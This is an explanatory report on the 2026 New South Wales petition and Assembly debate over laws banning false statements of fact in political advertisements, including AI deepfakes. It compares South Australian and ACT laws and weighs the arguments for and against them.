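# The New South Wales debate on truth in political advertising and AI deepfakes

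## The petition, the debate of 12 November 2026 and its result

On 12 November 2026 the Legislative Assembly, the lower house of the New South Wales Parliament, debated a petition from 31,537 residents who wanted a law against false statements of fact in political advertisements. The state has no general law of this kind, so a party may lawfully tell voters that its opponent plans a new tax or a cut to a government service, even if it knows that no such plan exists. South Australia has prohibited such advertisements for about forty years, and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra, adopted a similar law in 2020. Neither the Labor government nor the opposition, a coalition of the Liberal and National parties, committed to such a law for New South Wales, which is due to vote on 13 March 2027.

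The dispute is older than generative AI, but AI has changed what people are arguing about. In March 2026 New South Wales banned some AI deepfakes during election periods, but some members of parliament want a wider law. The question for the Assembly was whether to prohibit false statements of fact however people make them, not only in deepfakes.

### What the law already covered

A truth in political advertising law prohibits political advertisements containing statements of fact that are inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. It is much narrower than a ban on lying in politics. It does not cover opinions, so a candidate may call the government a failure, however unfairly. It also does not cover small errors that would not materially mislead anyone. Supporters in New South Wales have in mind specific, checkable claims that are likely to change votes, and their most common example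 is an invented tax.

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or audio recording that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Deepfakes and false statements of fact overlap only in part. For example, a printed leaflet about an invented tax contains a false statement but no deepfake, while a deepfake video of a state treasurer juggling banknotes may not assert any fact.

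New South Wales electoral law defines electoral material as anything containing matter that is intended to, or could, affect an election result or influence a vote, so the term covers far more than paid advertisements. Under the same law, the election period runs from the issue of the writ, the formal order for an election, until 6 pm on election day.

New South Wales already punished one kind of electoral falsehood, false information about how to vote. The offence covers a leaflet that tells people to mark the ballot paper in a way that would make their vote invalid, but not one that describes an invented tax. The law leaves parties to dispute claims about why voters should prefer one candidate to another.

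The petition slightly overstates its case when it opens by claiming that it is "perfectly legal to publish misleading political advertising in NSW". This is true of misleading claims about policies and records, which make up most of what parties argue about, but that offence and the deepfake ban, both in force, prohibit some other misleading advertisements.

### The petition

Michelle Millner, a New South Wales resident, launched the petition, "Stop Misleading Ads at Next Year's Election", on 11 June 2026 with the Australia Institute, a think tank. Jacqui Scruby, the independent member for Pittwater, on Sydney's northern beaches, sponsored it in the Assembly. The petitioners asked the Assembly to call on the government to "legislate truth in political advertising laws before the ...". They pointed to the laws in South Australia and the ACT and cited Australia Institute polling that found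 wide public support. They also said that Australian businesses may not engage in misleading conduct, while politicians face no such rule. Pittwater Online News' *Outlaw lies in NSW Politics Ahead of next Election* (2026) includes the petition's full text.

The petitioners left almost all the details open, including the penalty and who would enforce the law, though South Australia's law was the obvious model. Millner could not have attached a draft bill, because the Assembly's rules forbid attachments to an ordinary petition. When press reports later mentioned "the proposed legislation", they were referring to the general principle behind the petition, which was already law in South Australia.

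The text also does not mention AI. The politicians who backed the petition raised it. Nearly all of the known backers sit on the crossbench, the members of parliament who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition parties. The Australia Institute's *New push to outlaw lies in NSW politics ahead of next election* (2026) quotes five of them. Alex Greenwich, the independent member for Sydney, spoke of misinformation spreading "including through AI". Kobi Shetty, the Greens member for Balmain, thought the risk was "at an all-time high" because of AI. Phil Donato, the independent member for Orange, also cited the rise of AI, while Joe McGirr, the independent member for Wagga Wagga, based his support on honesty and public trust in general. Scruby tied the petition most directly to existing law, saying that New South Wales had recently legislated on deepfake abuse but that "reform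 has not gone far enough".

A sixth supporter was Michael Regan, the independent member for Wakehurst. "If the major parties have nothing to hide, this should get universal support," he told George (2026), in *Pressure grows for truth in political advertising laws ahead of NSW election*. This argument is weak, because a party with nothing to hide might still oppose such a law if it distrusted whoever would decide which claims are false.

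Most of the press coverage comes from people with an interest in the outcome. George's report appeared in The Point, a news and opinion site published by the Australia Institute, which helped to start the petition. Bill Browne, who directs the institute's Democracy & Accountability Program, wrote opinion pieces about the petition for The Point and the news site The New Daily. The coverage may still be accurate, and the Parliament's own documents can be used to check dates and procedure, but a campaigner chose which facts to print and which speakers to quote.

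The petition had more than 7,000 signatures on 1 July, according to *NSW's truth in politics petition is part of a long democratic tradition* (Browne, 2026). Later that month, NSW Parliament's *ePetitions* page listed 16,669 signatures and a closing date of Sunday 30 August 2026. The final count was 31,537.

In The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026), Browne called Millner's petition the fourth-most popular electronic petition in the state's history. The ranking is plausible. A petition on firearms policy had drawn more than 98,000 signatures earlier in the year, and one on bail law had 31,915 in July with weeks still to run, so at least two had more signatures than Millner's 31,537. That number is good evidence that a committed group exists, but it is well under one per cent of the state's more than eight million people, and an established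 think tank was promoting the petition. Measuring everyone else's views requires polling, and the figure the campaign used, 89 per cent support among residents, also came from the think tank.

### How an e-petition reaches the floor

The NSW Legislative Assembly first allowed electronic petitions in July 2020, under temporary rules, and agreed to make them permanent in November 2021, according to its *Guide to Chamber Procedure* (2023). Under its *Consolidated Standing and Sessional Orders* (2023), a petitioner has 250 words to make the request and needs at least five supporters before the petition opens to the public. The petition then stays open for three, twelve or twenty-four weeks, and only residents of New South Wales may sign. A member of the Assembly must also agree to present it. Members sometimes do this as a courtesy for causes they do not share, but Scruby supported this one from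 the start.

When a petition reaches 500 signatures, the responsible minister must give the Assembly a written response within 35 days. At 20,000 signatures, or 10,000 for a paper petition, it is automatically debated. Browne thinks no other Australian jurisdiction gives petitions this power. It matters most to people outside the large parties, who have few other ways to raise a subject before the whole house.

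The Assembly holds these debates on Thursdays, in the order it receives the petitions, so a popular petition can wait behind others. That may be why the debate took place more than ten weeks after the petition closed. Two other petitions open in July, the one on bail and one about a prison in Goulburn, had already passed 20,000 signatures.

The debate is allotted thirty minutes. The first speaker has five minutes, four other members have five minutes each, a minister has three minutes to respond, and the first speaker has two minutes to reply. The house can extend this by giving leave, meaning that no member present objects. Judy Hannan, the member for Wollondilly, spoke by leave when the Assembly debated the firearms petition in March 2026 (Hannan, 2026, *Petition Debate*).

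Members debate a fixed motion, "That the House take note of the petition". Millner's petition asked the Assembly to call on the government to legislate, but the motion contains no such call. Even if the House agreed to it unanimously, it would only be acknowledging the petition, not asking anyone to act. *Petitioning the Assembly*, the NSW Legislative Assembly's advice to the public, states that a petition "does not compel the Parliament to take action".

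Only a bill can become law, and the NSW Legislative Assembly's *Standing Orders* (2023) set out a separate and slower process for bills. A member introduces the bill and explains it in a speech. Debate then stops for at least five clear days so that other members can study the text, unless the house agrees to treat the bill as urgent. If the Assembly passes the bill, it goes to the upper house, the Legislative Council, and then to the Governor for assent. Members who are not ministers may also introduce bills, so the crossbench could introduce one without the government's permission, but it needed the votes of at least one large party to pass it.

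Petition debates sometimes come before a change of policy. Browne credits New South Wales petitions with leading to action on the teaching of consent in schools and on compensation for victims of violent crime. But he is a campaigner who chose successful examples, and he does not say how many petitions the Assembly debated and the government then ignored.

### What the speakers said

On the morning of the debate, Thursday 12 November, Browne argued in The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) that politicians in other states were already using AI recklessly in their advertisements, and that the New South Wales petition offered a better way forward. The speeches discussed AI less than his article might suggest. The quotations that follow come from a report published a week later, The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political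 ads* (2026), which links them to Hansard, the official transcript.

Scruby wanted the law. She called the arguments against it a "bit of a cop-out" and pointed out that South Australia and the ACT already had such legislation. "It really shows that we are not being brave," she told the Assembly. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that such a law cannot work at all, but it does less to show whether New South Wales, with several times South Australia's population, could run one as easily, or whether the South Australian law has made campaigns more honest.

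Regan spoke in support and gave the most weight to technology, warning that the potential to create and spread convincing political misinformation had never been greater. He asked both large parties for a bill within days, suggesting it would be great to finish the parliamentary term "with this one piece of legislation, united together and moving forward".

Labor minister Jenny Aitchison, speaking for the government, accepted that there was a problem. She said someone had used push polling against her during the 2023 election. A push poll looks like an opinion survey but is meant to influence voters, and its questions are deliberately misleading. Aitchison told the Assembly that nobody needs "a camera or a video" to distort the truth.

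Aitchison's example is awkward for the government's position because it shows that people can deceive voters without deepfakes. A ban on deepfakes leaves much of that deception lawful, which is the petitioners' complaint. But the law they propose might not cover push polling either. A caller who asks "Would you still vote for her if you learned that she had misused public money?" implies an accusation without stating it. A law limited to statements of fact in advertisements could miss that call, depending on how it defined an advertisement and how readily a court would treat a question as a statement. Aitchison's story is therefore better evidence that the deepfake ban is too narrow than that the petitioners' law is the right remedy.

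She did not offer that remedy. She referred to a parliamentary committee's 2024 report, which had identified practical challenges in implementing such a law, and added, "But that does not mean that we walk away." She also pointed to legislation from earlier in the year against certain AI-generated political material. Her remarks suggest the government's position was that it had dealt with the newest part of the problem and that the rest was difficult but worth pursuing, though she gave no date for it.

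The Coalition gave no commitment either, according to The Point. The two sides that form every New South Wales government have therefore both declined to promise a law. That is a weaker position than opposing one, and it leaves both free to change position later.

### The result and the time left

The debate produced no law and no promise of one. Browne still welcomed it, saying, "For once, it was the people – not the politicians – who decided what Parliament debated". The petitioners had indeed forced the Assembly to spend half an hour on a subject that neither large party had been eager to raise, and a minister had agreed on the record that the problem was real.

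They lacked the government's support. In July Browne had argued that the numbers for a law were "already there" if Labor, under the Premier, Chris Minns, wanted one. In September he pointed out that Greens votes could be decisive in the upper house, and the Greens were in favour. He published no tally for either chamber, but his reasoning is sound enough. With the crossbench willing, a Labor bill would have had a good chance of passing, but a crossbench bill could not pass without Labor or the Coalition.

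By 12 November there was also very little time left to pass a law. The Assembly's last scheduled sitting day before the election was 26 November, and it normally sits on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, so at most six ordinary sitting days remained after the debate. In theory, that was still enough. If a minister had introduced a bill on Tuesday 17 November, the five clear days would have ended on Sunday 22 November, and members could have resumed debate and voted in the final week. The Legislative Council would then have had to pass the bill almost at once. Declaring the bill urgent would have avoided the five-day wait.

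Governments do move that fast when they want to, and Browne had noted in September that Victoria overhauled its entire voting system only three months before its own election. But a truth in political advertising law is poorly suited to a hurried timetable, because it has to specify who judges a claim, how fast, and with what penalty. The 2024 committee had found practical difficulties even without a deadline. Parties, broadcasters and the NSW Electoral Commission, the independent body that runs the state's elections and enforces their rules, would have had less than four months to prepare. To have the law in place for this election, the government would have needed to start around the time Millner launched her petition, if not earlier.

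No such bill appears to have followed the debate, and neither Labor nor the Coalition appears to have promised one. The Point concluded on 19 November that the state was heading for an election without the law, and the last scheduled sitting day has since passed. Either party could still announce a policy during the campaign for the next parliament to enact. But unless the government recalls the current parliament, the campaign for the March 2027 election will run under the rules in force on the day of the debate, and false claims about an opponent's tax plans will remain lawful, as they were at the last election.

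## The case for banning false statements of fact in political advertisements

The petition's supporters want a law that would make parties withdraw false factual claims from their advertisements and deter them from making such claims. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties had already called for such a law when a parliamentary committee reviewed the 2023 state election. The council's support carries some weight because civil liberties groups usually distrust limits on speech.

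### Accurate information and the duty to vote

The simplest argument is that people vote partly on what they expect each party to do in government, so a false claim about a party's plans can lead them to reject the party they would otherwise have preferred. They cannot take the vote back when they learn the truth. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties lists "the undermining of an informed populace" among the harms of misleading political advertising. Law professor George Williams made a similar case to the federal parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters (the federal committee) when it reviewed the 2022 federal election. "Truth is fundamental to democracy," he argued, and he gave scare campaigns about death taxes and Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, as examples of what federal law allows. His evidence appears in *Trust in the electoral system*, a chapter of the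 committee's interim report.

Many of the petition's backers talk more about trust. Millner called truth in political advertising "vital to restoring public trust" and said that without laws on it "our democracy is broken", according to the Australia Institute. Three of the four harms on the civil liberties council's list also concern trust or legitimacy. This argument is weaker than one based on the voter's choice, which a ban could protect even if trust in politicians did not rise. Trust in politics has fallen for many reasons, and repeated official findings that parties had misled voters might lower it further, at least at first. A false claim also does most damage when voters trust the politician who makes it.

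Scruby hopes campaigns will be "a contest of ideas" and complains about "rage bait, scare tactics and misleading claims". The law she supports would prohibit only some of the misleading claims. A party could still enrage or frighten voters with opinions and true statements.

Compulsory voting adds to the argument about choice. New South Wales fines people who fail to vote without a good reason, which brings to the polls many people who follow politics only a little. They may know a party mainly through its own advertisements and those of its opponents. If the state makes these people choose, it arguably owes them some protection from invented facts about the choice, just as a court that compels people to serve on a jury also controls the evidence they hear. That protection need not be a ban, since the state could instead pay for neutral information about each party's policies.

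### The comparison with consumer law

Supporters often compare parties with businesses. Browne (2024) made this comparison to the New South Wales electoral matters committee in *Inquiry into the 2023 NSW election*. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. It covers far more people and kinds of conduct than a law on election advertisements would, and a business can breach it without meaning to deceive. Courts routinely decide these cases, so Browne sees no reason why they could not also decide whether a party told the truth about a tax.

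He added examples from outside commerce. Witnesses before New South Wales parliamentary committees give evidence on oath or affirmation, and can be imprisoned for up to five years for making a knowingly false statement, for example about a party's tax plans. Under electoral law, the party would not even risk a fine for making the same false statement to every household in the state.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces consumer law, doubts the comparison. It told the federal committee that dealings between a customer and a seller have "a greater degree of clarity", whereas political debate often consists of "battles of ideas, thoughts and opinions". That is a good reason not to extend consumer law to politics. It is a weaker objection to a separate law covering only statements of fact, although someone would still have to decide which statements those are. Browne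 also quoted a warning from Andrew Bell, the state's Chief Justice, that such laws "may raise difficult questions about the institutional competence of courts". Bell accepted, however, that consumer law already makes judges "arbiters of truth".

The comparison with business is also inexact, because the petitioners' model would hold politicians to a looser standard. In September, Browne wrote in The New Daily that voters wanted politicians held to "the same standard" as business owners. But a business can breach consumer law with a literally true statement if the overall impression misleads customers, while a party can breach South Australia's law only if its statement is inaccurate as well as misleading.

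### Why the method should not matter

A party that wants voters to believe its opponent plans a death tax (a tax on inheritances) could print the claim on a leaflet or use AI to make a video in which the opposing leader appears to announce the tax. Both give voters the same false belief, but a ban on deepfakes stops only the video. This is the supporters' best answer to anyone who thinks New South Wales did enough in March 2026.

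There are still reasons to treat the video differently, since it supplies false evidence along with the false claim and uses a real person's face and voice without permission. Supporters can accept this and ask for both laws. Browne suggested adding a deepfake ban to any truth in political advertising law, as South Australia has done. His example was a deepfake of Peter Dutton, then the opposition leader, that circulated on the Chinese app RedNote during the 2025 federal election. In it, Dutton appeared to speak Mandarin and propose a ban on the Aboriginal flag.

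The example also shows a limit of the model he favours. South Australia's rules cover only advertisements, and a video that users share on an app may not count as one. Even if it does, the authorities need to know who published it before they can ask that person to take it down.

### How South Australia's law works

The Australia Institute wants the law to cover only advertising and to exempt opinions and predictions. Browne told the electoral matters committee that the NSW Electoral Commission would be very suitable to run the system, but that Parliament could also create a dedicated body.

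The model for the ban is section 113 of South Australia's *Electoral Act 1985*. It applies to anyone who "authorises, causes or permits the publication" of an electoral advertisement that fails its test. This includes the party official who approves the advertisement and the candidate who orders it. The word "permits" may also cover a newspaper or broadcaster that agrees to run it.

The advertisement can take any form, such as a leaflet, billboard, television spot or social media post. It must contain "electoral matter", which the Electoral Commission of South Australia, following the Act, defines as matter "calculated to affect the result of an election". The term resembles the New South Wales term "electoral material", but section 113 applies only to electoral matter in advertisements. A premier can therefore make a false claim at a press conference that her party could not lawfully put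 on a billboard. The section applies all year, not only during campaigns.

The advertisement must also contain "a statement purporting to be a statement of fact". The word "purporting" puts the focus on how the advertiser presented the claim. A party that presents a guess as a fact should not be able to escape the ban by saying later that it was only guessing.

The statement must then be both inaccurate and misleading, in the words of the test "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". Suppose a party correctly says that its opponent voted against a pay rise for nurses, but leaves out that the opponent wanted a larger one. The statement is misleading but accurate, so it is lawful. A leaflet that gives the wrong date for the vote is inaccurate, but it is also lawful because the error is unlikely to mislead anyone about anything important.

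Campaigners often speak of outlawing lies, but section 113 does not require the advertiser to have known that the statement was false. The section provides one defence, and the defendant has to establish both parts of it:

- the defendant took no part in determining the content of the advertisement
- the defendant could not reasonably have known that the statement was inaccurate and misleading

The rule protects a broadcaster that ran the advertisement in good faith, but not a candidate who wrote it and sincerely believed it. This gives parties a strong reason to check their facts before they publish, which is what supporters want, but it is stricter than the word "lies" suggests.

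The maximum fine is $5,000 for an individual and $25,000 for a corporation, with no prison term. The same Act allows up to seven years in prison for bribing a voter. A large party could treat the fine as a cost of advertising. Browne does not see the light penalties as a weakness, because he thinks the law should mainly correct false claims rather than punish whoever makes them.

Enforcement usually begins with a request. If the state's Electoral Commissioner is satisfied that an advertisement fails the test, the commissioner may ask the advertiser to withdraw it, to publish a retraction in specified words, or both. The commission's guidance uses "may require", but the Act uses "request", and the advertiser can refuse. Refusing is risky because a court that later convicts the advertiser will take its response into account when setting the fine.

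The commission told the federal committee that when it judges complaints, it takes advice from the Crown Solicitor's Office, the state government's lawyers, who are on standby almost around the clock during the two-week voting period. Browne's claim that such laws need "only a handful of staff" appears to leave out these lawyers. New South Wales would need similar help or a larger commission.

If an advertiser refuses a request, the commissioner can apply to the Supreme Court for an order to withdraw the advertisement or publish a retraction. The court must first be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the advertisement fails the test. This is the standard for a criminal conviction, which is demanding for an order that may only require a party to correct a leaflet. Under section 113, only the commissioner can apply for this order, so a rival party cannot use it to bypass the commissioner.

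The most drastic remedy is to void an election. A candidate or a qualified voter can petition the Supreme Court, sitting as the Court of Disputed Returns, within 40 days of the return of the writ (the formal report of the result). The court may declare the election void if it finds, on the balance of probabilities, that misleading advertising affected the result. Browne notes that this would apply only to the affected seat, not to the whole state. Outside a very close contest, the effect on the result would be hard to prove, because ballots are secret and people often cannot say what changed their minds. By contrast, if the winning candidate bribed voters, the court may void the election even if the bribes did not affect the result.

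The South Australian Government's *Electoral (Miscellaneous) Amendment Act 2024* (2024) later added separate rules for AI. The rules prohibit AI-generated electoral advertisements that show a real person doing something they did not do, unless that person consented in writing. AI-generated advertisements must also carry a label stating that AI generated or altered the content. In a video, a voice must read the label for at least three seconds, and the words must stay on screen throughout. The commissioner can request an advertisement's withdrawal and apply to the Supreme Court, as under section 113.

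The 2024 Act did not change section 113, so an advertiser could break both sets of rules with one video. The maximum fine for a corporation is $10,000 for a deepfake, which is lower than the maximum for a misleading leaflet.

### One claim in three wordings

Imagine that Party X has promised not to tax inheritances and has no plan to do so. Its opponent, Party Y, is choosing between three advertisements.

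The statement "Party X will introduce a death tax" is the most likely to break the law. Most readers would take it as a claim about what Party X now plans, even though Party Y could call it a prediction because nobody can know what a future government will do. The claim is inaccurate because Party X has no such plan. It is misleading because it would make people believe otherwise, and the error is material because a new tax on inheritances could easily change a vote.

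AAP's *Utterly remarkable intervention on eve of by-election* reports that, during a by-election in Adelaide, the Liberal Party withdrew a claim about "SA Labor's new GP patient tax" and acknowledged that the commissioner had found it inaccurate and misleading. The wording probably made the claim easier to judge, because it treated the tax as something that already existed.

A ban on false statements of fact would still let Party Y print "Party X cannot be trusted on tax", because this is an opinion that no document could prove or disprove. If Party Y added a false reason, such as "it voted for a death tax in May", the ban would apply, because the record of the vote would disprove it.

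"Party X's plan could lead to new taxes" would probably be lawful as well. Party Y claims very little by saying "could", since almost any plan could lead to new taxes in some circumstances. But the phrase "Party X's plan" implies that a plan exists. If Party X had published no plan, it could complain that the advertisement contained a false statement of fact.

All three sentences might worry a voter who expects to inherit a house, so a well-advised party could drop the first, run the third and keep much of the effect. Critics can fairly call that a loophole. The change is still some help to voters, because they can see from "could" that Party Y is speculating, whereas "will" implies that the matter is settled. To close the loophole, Parliament would have to restrict predictions and opinions, which the Australia Institute does not want.

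### How the ACT's law differs

Labor, Liberal and Greens members voted unanimously for the ACT's version, according to Browne, and it took effect in July 2021. Elections ACT's *Misleading electoral advertising* explains the offence, section 297A of the territory's Electoral Act. Its central test is worded the same as South Australia's. Yee-Fui Ng of Monash University, who compared the two laws for the Susan McKinnon Foundation in 2024, found the defence is also the same in substance.

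The ACT's offence applies to a person who "disseminates" an advertisement or authorises others to do so, while South Australia's applies to a person who authorises, causes or permits publication. The ACT also defines electoral matter more broadly, to include any comment, even implicit, on the performance of the government, the opposition or a candidate. The federal committee reported that the ACT's fines are higher, at up to $8,000 for an individual and $40,500 for a corporation.

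The larger differences concern enforcement. Under the Electoral Act published by the ACT Government (2026), the commissioner must investigate every complaint of a breach, or refer it to another authority, unless there are reasonable grounds to think the complaint is frivolous or vexatious. The commissioner can also refer a case to the Director of Public Prosecutions. Both the commissioner and candidates can ask the Supreme Court for an injunction against conduct that breaches the Act.

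If New South Wales copied that last rule, a candidate who thought the commission too slow could go straight to court. This would help candidates who faced a damaging false claim in the final week of a campaign and could afford lawyers, but it would also give well-funded parties another way to harass opponents.

### What the polls can show

Supporters rely on the Australia Institute's polls. Ng cites its 2019 survey, in which 84 per cent of Australians favoured truth in political advertising laws. After the 2022 federal election, the institute found that 86 per cent wanted such laws in place by the next election. The Australia Institute (2025) then put support at 89 per cent, and in 2026 it gave the same figure for New South Wales residents. Its press release on the petition did not include the sample size, dates or question wording. The state figure may come from a separate poll with the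 same result, or from the earlier research.

Support was between 84 and 89 per cent each time, so it is very unlikely that most people oppose the idea, even if the sponsor's choice of questions raised the numbers somewhat.

The polls are weaker evidence of support for any particular law than for the general principle. The name "truth in political advertising" is flattering, and few people would tell a pollster they opposed truth. Someone who likes the principle may not have thought about whether the law should punish honest mistakes, or whether a public official should be able to ask a party to withdraw an advertisement days before an election. Support might be lower if the question included those details. Broad support also doesn't show that many people would change their vote over the issue, which may be why both large parties felt able to decline.

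The institute's research after the 2022 election also found that 73 per cent of voters had come across political advertisements that they knew to be misleading. This shows that the complaint is common, but not how many advertisements contained false statements of fact. Partisans readily see deceit in the other side's advertisements, and many people would call an unfair opinion misleading even though section 113 would allow it. The figure also leaves out people who believed a false advertisement and so did not know that it misled them, and these are the voters the law is most meant to protect.

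## The case against making an official the judge of political claims

Any ban on false statements needs someone to decide which statements are false, and much of the opposition in New South Wales is about who would decide. The Australia Institute suggested the NSW Electoral Commission, but the commission does not want the job, and the Liberal Party thinks no official should have it.

### Why the NSW Electoral Commission does not want the role

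The electoral matters committee asked for views on truth in political advertising when it reviewed the 2023 state election. In *Administration of the 2023 NSW State election and other matters* (2024), the NSW Electoral Commission took no position on whether the state should have a law requiring it, but objected to being the regulator.

The commission already acts against false information about how elections work. Before the 2023 election it published a register of such claims, and it asks online platforms to remove false posts that also break the rules on electoral material. It regards judging what parties say about each other as a "materially different" task. That distinction is sound because the commission runs the vote and so knows when and how people can cast a ballot, but it has no special knowledge of whether a party plans to sell a water company.

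The commission's main worry is that judging political claims would damage trust in its other work. In its *Answers to supplementary questions*, it said that it deals with parties all year because it registers them and administers the laws on their funding. A party that lost a ruling on a tax claim would still depend on the same officials to register it and count its votes. The commission feared that the party and its supporters would come to suspect bias in all of this work, which could happen even if every ruling were correct.

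Tom Rogers, then head of the Australian Electoral Commission, had made the same point to the federal committee in 2022. *Administration of the 2023 NSW State Election and Other Matters* (2024), by the Liberal Party of Australia's NSW Division, quotes his warning that a commissioner who rules on a fact is "alienating a large proportion of the population". Like the New South Wales commission, Rogers objected to the choice of judge, but he also saw "a role for some form of truth in advertising" and wished success to whoever took it on.

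Supporters have two replies. Australia Institute Tasmania's *Submission to inquiry into the Electoral Amendment Bill 2024* (2025) noted that the commissions in South Australia and the ACT had raised the same objections, and that both parliaments gave them the job anyway. This shows only that the objections failed to persuade those parliaments. The stronger reply comes from the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *‘Truth in Political Advertising’ Laws*, which reports interviews with 21 people, most of them in South Australia, including politicians, party officials and electoral commissioners. The South Australian interviewees thought the job had not damaged their commission's reputation for impartiality. They know the system well, but they are not the ordinary voters whose trust the New South Wales commission fears losing.

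The commission is also worried about workload. Complaints would arrive during the campaign, and more money would solve only part of the problem, because senior staff would have to answer for the rulings personally, which would take them away from running the election. South Australia's Electoral Commissioner, Mick Sherry, told the federal committee that during the voting period these complaints took up "the vast majority of my time". He said he would be reluctant to delegate the decisions even if the law let him, because they determine what voters get to see.

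Sherry's office received 38 complaints at the 2018 South Australian election and 122 in 2022. It raised the number of staff handling them from two to five, and he expected to need at least ten in future. The New South Wales commission argued that it would need considerably more, since its state has over 5.5 million voters and South Australia has 1.2 million. Comparing voter numbers probably exaggerates the difference in workload, because an advertisement needs one ruling however many people see it. New South Wales has 93 lower-house seats and South Australia has 47, so if complaints followed the number of local contests, the workload would be roughly double South Australia's. That would still be a large new task in the busiest weeks of the commission's four-year cycle.

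### What the electoral matters committee found

The NSW Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters reported on 31 October 2024, after receiving 38 submissions and hearing 33 witnesses on every aspect of the election. Its chair, the Labor upper house member Peter Primrose, announced in *Committee makes recommendations to improve NSW state elections* (2024) that the committee had found truth in political advertising laws "would not be an effective way to respond to misinformation ...". Primrose acknowledged some support for the laws but said the committee had heard of practical difficulties in implementing them. After the 2019 election, the committee had also advised against changing the law on truth in advertising.

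Aitchison cited this report in the November 2026 debate when she spoke of practical challenges. The committee's finding was more negative than her summary, since a law can be difficult to run and still be worth having. But the finding also concerns a broader problem than the one the petitioners raised. Much election misinformation consists of rumours and anonymous posts, which no advertising law would stop. Someone could accept that such a law is a poor response to misinformation in general and still want it to stop parties from running ads about invented taxes.

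Two of the committee's 26 recommendations dealt with misleading or unlawful material. The committee asked the government to consider strengthening the commission's capacity to act against misinformation about electoral processes, and to consider raising the penalties for electoral material that breaks existing rules. Ministers accepted both recommendations in the NSW Government's *Government response* of 30 April 2025. They promised a bill on penalties, but promised only to keep supporting "appropriate measures" on misinformation. The only existing power they mentioned was the commission's power to run education programs. Neither step would prevent a party from lying about its opponent's policies.

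Ministers responded to each of the committee's recommendations but did not comment on its findings. Because they neither adopted nor rejected its view of truth in political advertising laws, Aitchison could still say a year and a half later that the government had not abandoned the idea.

### Objections of principle

Having another body judge political claims could meet the NSW Electoral Commission's concerns, but it would not satisfy the state's Liberals. They told the committee that the power to decide whether political statements are factual should not belong to the Electoral Commissioner "or any other unelected official". They said voters should weigh candidates' arguments, and called this "their right - and their responsibility". Judges and expert panels are also unelected, so the objection applies to almost any body Parliament might choose.

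There are serious reasons not to make an official the judge of political claims. An official who wrongly rejects a true claim may remove it from the campaign, whereas a voter who makes the same mistake may change only one vote. Parties also have a strong incentive to answer false claims about themselves, and the money to do it. An official who orders a retraction in the last week of a close election is taking part in that election, even if they intend to be neutral.

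The Liberals' submission contains some of the best evidence against relying on voters and rival parties to counter false claims. In it, the party lists three Labor claims it calls "blatantly untrue": that the Coalition would privatise Medicare (2016), force pensioners onto a cashless debit card (2022) and privatise Sydney Water (2023). The Liberals say these lies helped Labor win office nationally and in New South Wales. If they are right, Coalition denials and voters' judgement did not prevent the damage. The Liberals could respond that an official would have done no better, since all three claims were about what a future government would do.

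The party also accepts that officials should judge some facts. It supports the existing offence of publishing misleading information about the election process and suggested a heavier penalty for it. It seems to believe that officials can judge claims about how to vote, but that claims about policy are too much a part of the political contest for them to judge. This distinction is reasonable, but it is harder to defend than a rule that the state should never decide what is true, because some political claims, such as those about a party's voting record, are as easy to check as the date of an election.

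The Liberals added that Labor had no mandate for the change because it had not put forward a specific proposal before the 2023 election. Labor could answer that objection by taking a proposal to the March 2027 election.

Another objection of principle is that no one can test most political claims for truth. The federal parliament tried a ban in 1983 and repealed it a year later on the advice of a parliamentary committee. The committee's majority thought that political advertising consists of "intangibles, ideas, policies and images", which no one can test for truth. They also thought the ban was too broad to work, because even a prediction or an opinion may imply a statement of present fact, and that a ban narrow enough to work would let dishonest advertisements through. They preferred to leave the matter to voters and defamation law, and the federal committee took a similar view in 1994.

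South Australia chose the narrow kind of ban. Anne Twomey (2024), a professor emerita of law at the University of Sydney, told the New South Wales inquiry in *Administration of the 2023 NSW State Election and Other Matters* that truth in political advertising is "a worthy aim, but an elusive one". She argued that a law like South Australia's can deal only with verifiable statements of fact, while campaigns mostly rely on promises, opinions, predictions and assertions that nobody can prove either way.

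She gave two South Australian examples. An independent candidate advertised that he would not support a Labor government, then supported one after he was elected. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to his election because nothing showed that he had intended to support Labor when he made the promise. In 2010 the same court held that calling a candidate "soft" on crime was an opinion, even though the facts offered to support it were flimsy.

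A party can also alarm voters without asserting anything, by asking a question. Twomey cited an advertisement from the 2023 referendum on the Voice, a proposed Indigenous advisory body, that asked whether the Voice would have a veto over Australian law. Parties can instead make the claim in a speech or press conference, and reporters will repeat it for free. Twomey therefore expected that such a law would rarely catch a professionally organised party.

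This is a strong argument against expecting much from a law on the South Australian model, which would do very little for people angry about broken promises. Extending the law to promises and opinions would make claims far harder to judge. The argument is weaker against having any law at all, because a ban that stops only the crudest falsehoods may still be useful. The Law Society of NSW, in *Inquiry into civics education, engagement, and participation in Australia* (2024), accepted that the balance with free speech is difficult but thought careful drafting could limit the effect of false information on election results. Mike Rann, a former Labor premier of South Australia, went further in the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising report Interview Summaries* (2024). He believed his state's law had prevented "bizarre examples" of false information seen elsewhere in Australia,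 partly because politicians fear the embarrassment of a public ruling against them. Rann has experience of the law, but he cannot know which advertisements parties would have run without it.

### Objections to the design

Twomey's death tax example shows how hard it can be to disprove a factual claim. Suppose Party Y advertises that Party X has a secret plan to tax inheritances. This is a statement of fact, but Party X can hardly prove that it has no such plan. Twomey asked whether Party X's politicians would have to hand over their emails and WhatsApp messages. Parliament could instead make Party Y show what evidence it had when it published the claim. That would be quicker and less intrusive, but it would restrict accusations that are true but hard to prove, and a court would probably examine such a rule closely under the implied freedom of political communication.

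Critics also expect parties to use complaints as a tactic. Sherry attributed part of the increase in complaints in South Australia to one major party hiring staff to monitor the other. Checking a rival's advertisements is legitimate, and the law depends on someone doing it, but weak complaints take up officials' time and give the complainant a headline. Sherry said that the vast majority of the complaints he received did not involve misleading material. The ACT's law lets its commissioner turn away frivolous complaints, but someone must still read them first.

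A failed complaint can help the party that made the disputed claim. In Twomey's example, the commission dismisses a complaint about Party Y's death tax claim because it cannot establish the truth, and Party Y then tells voters that the commission has vindicated the party. A ruling against Party Y might also do it little harm. Twomey recalled a person prosecuted in South Australia who said the fine was great value for money because of the free publicity.

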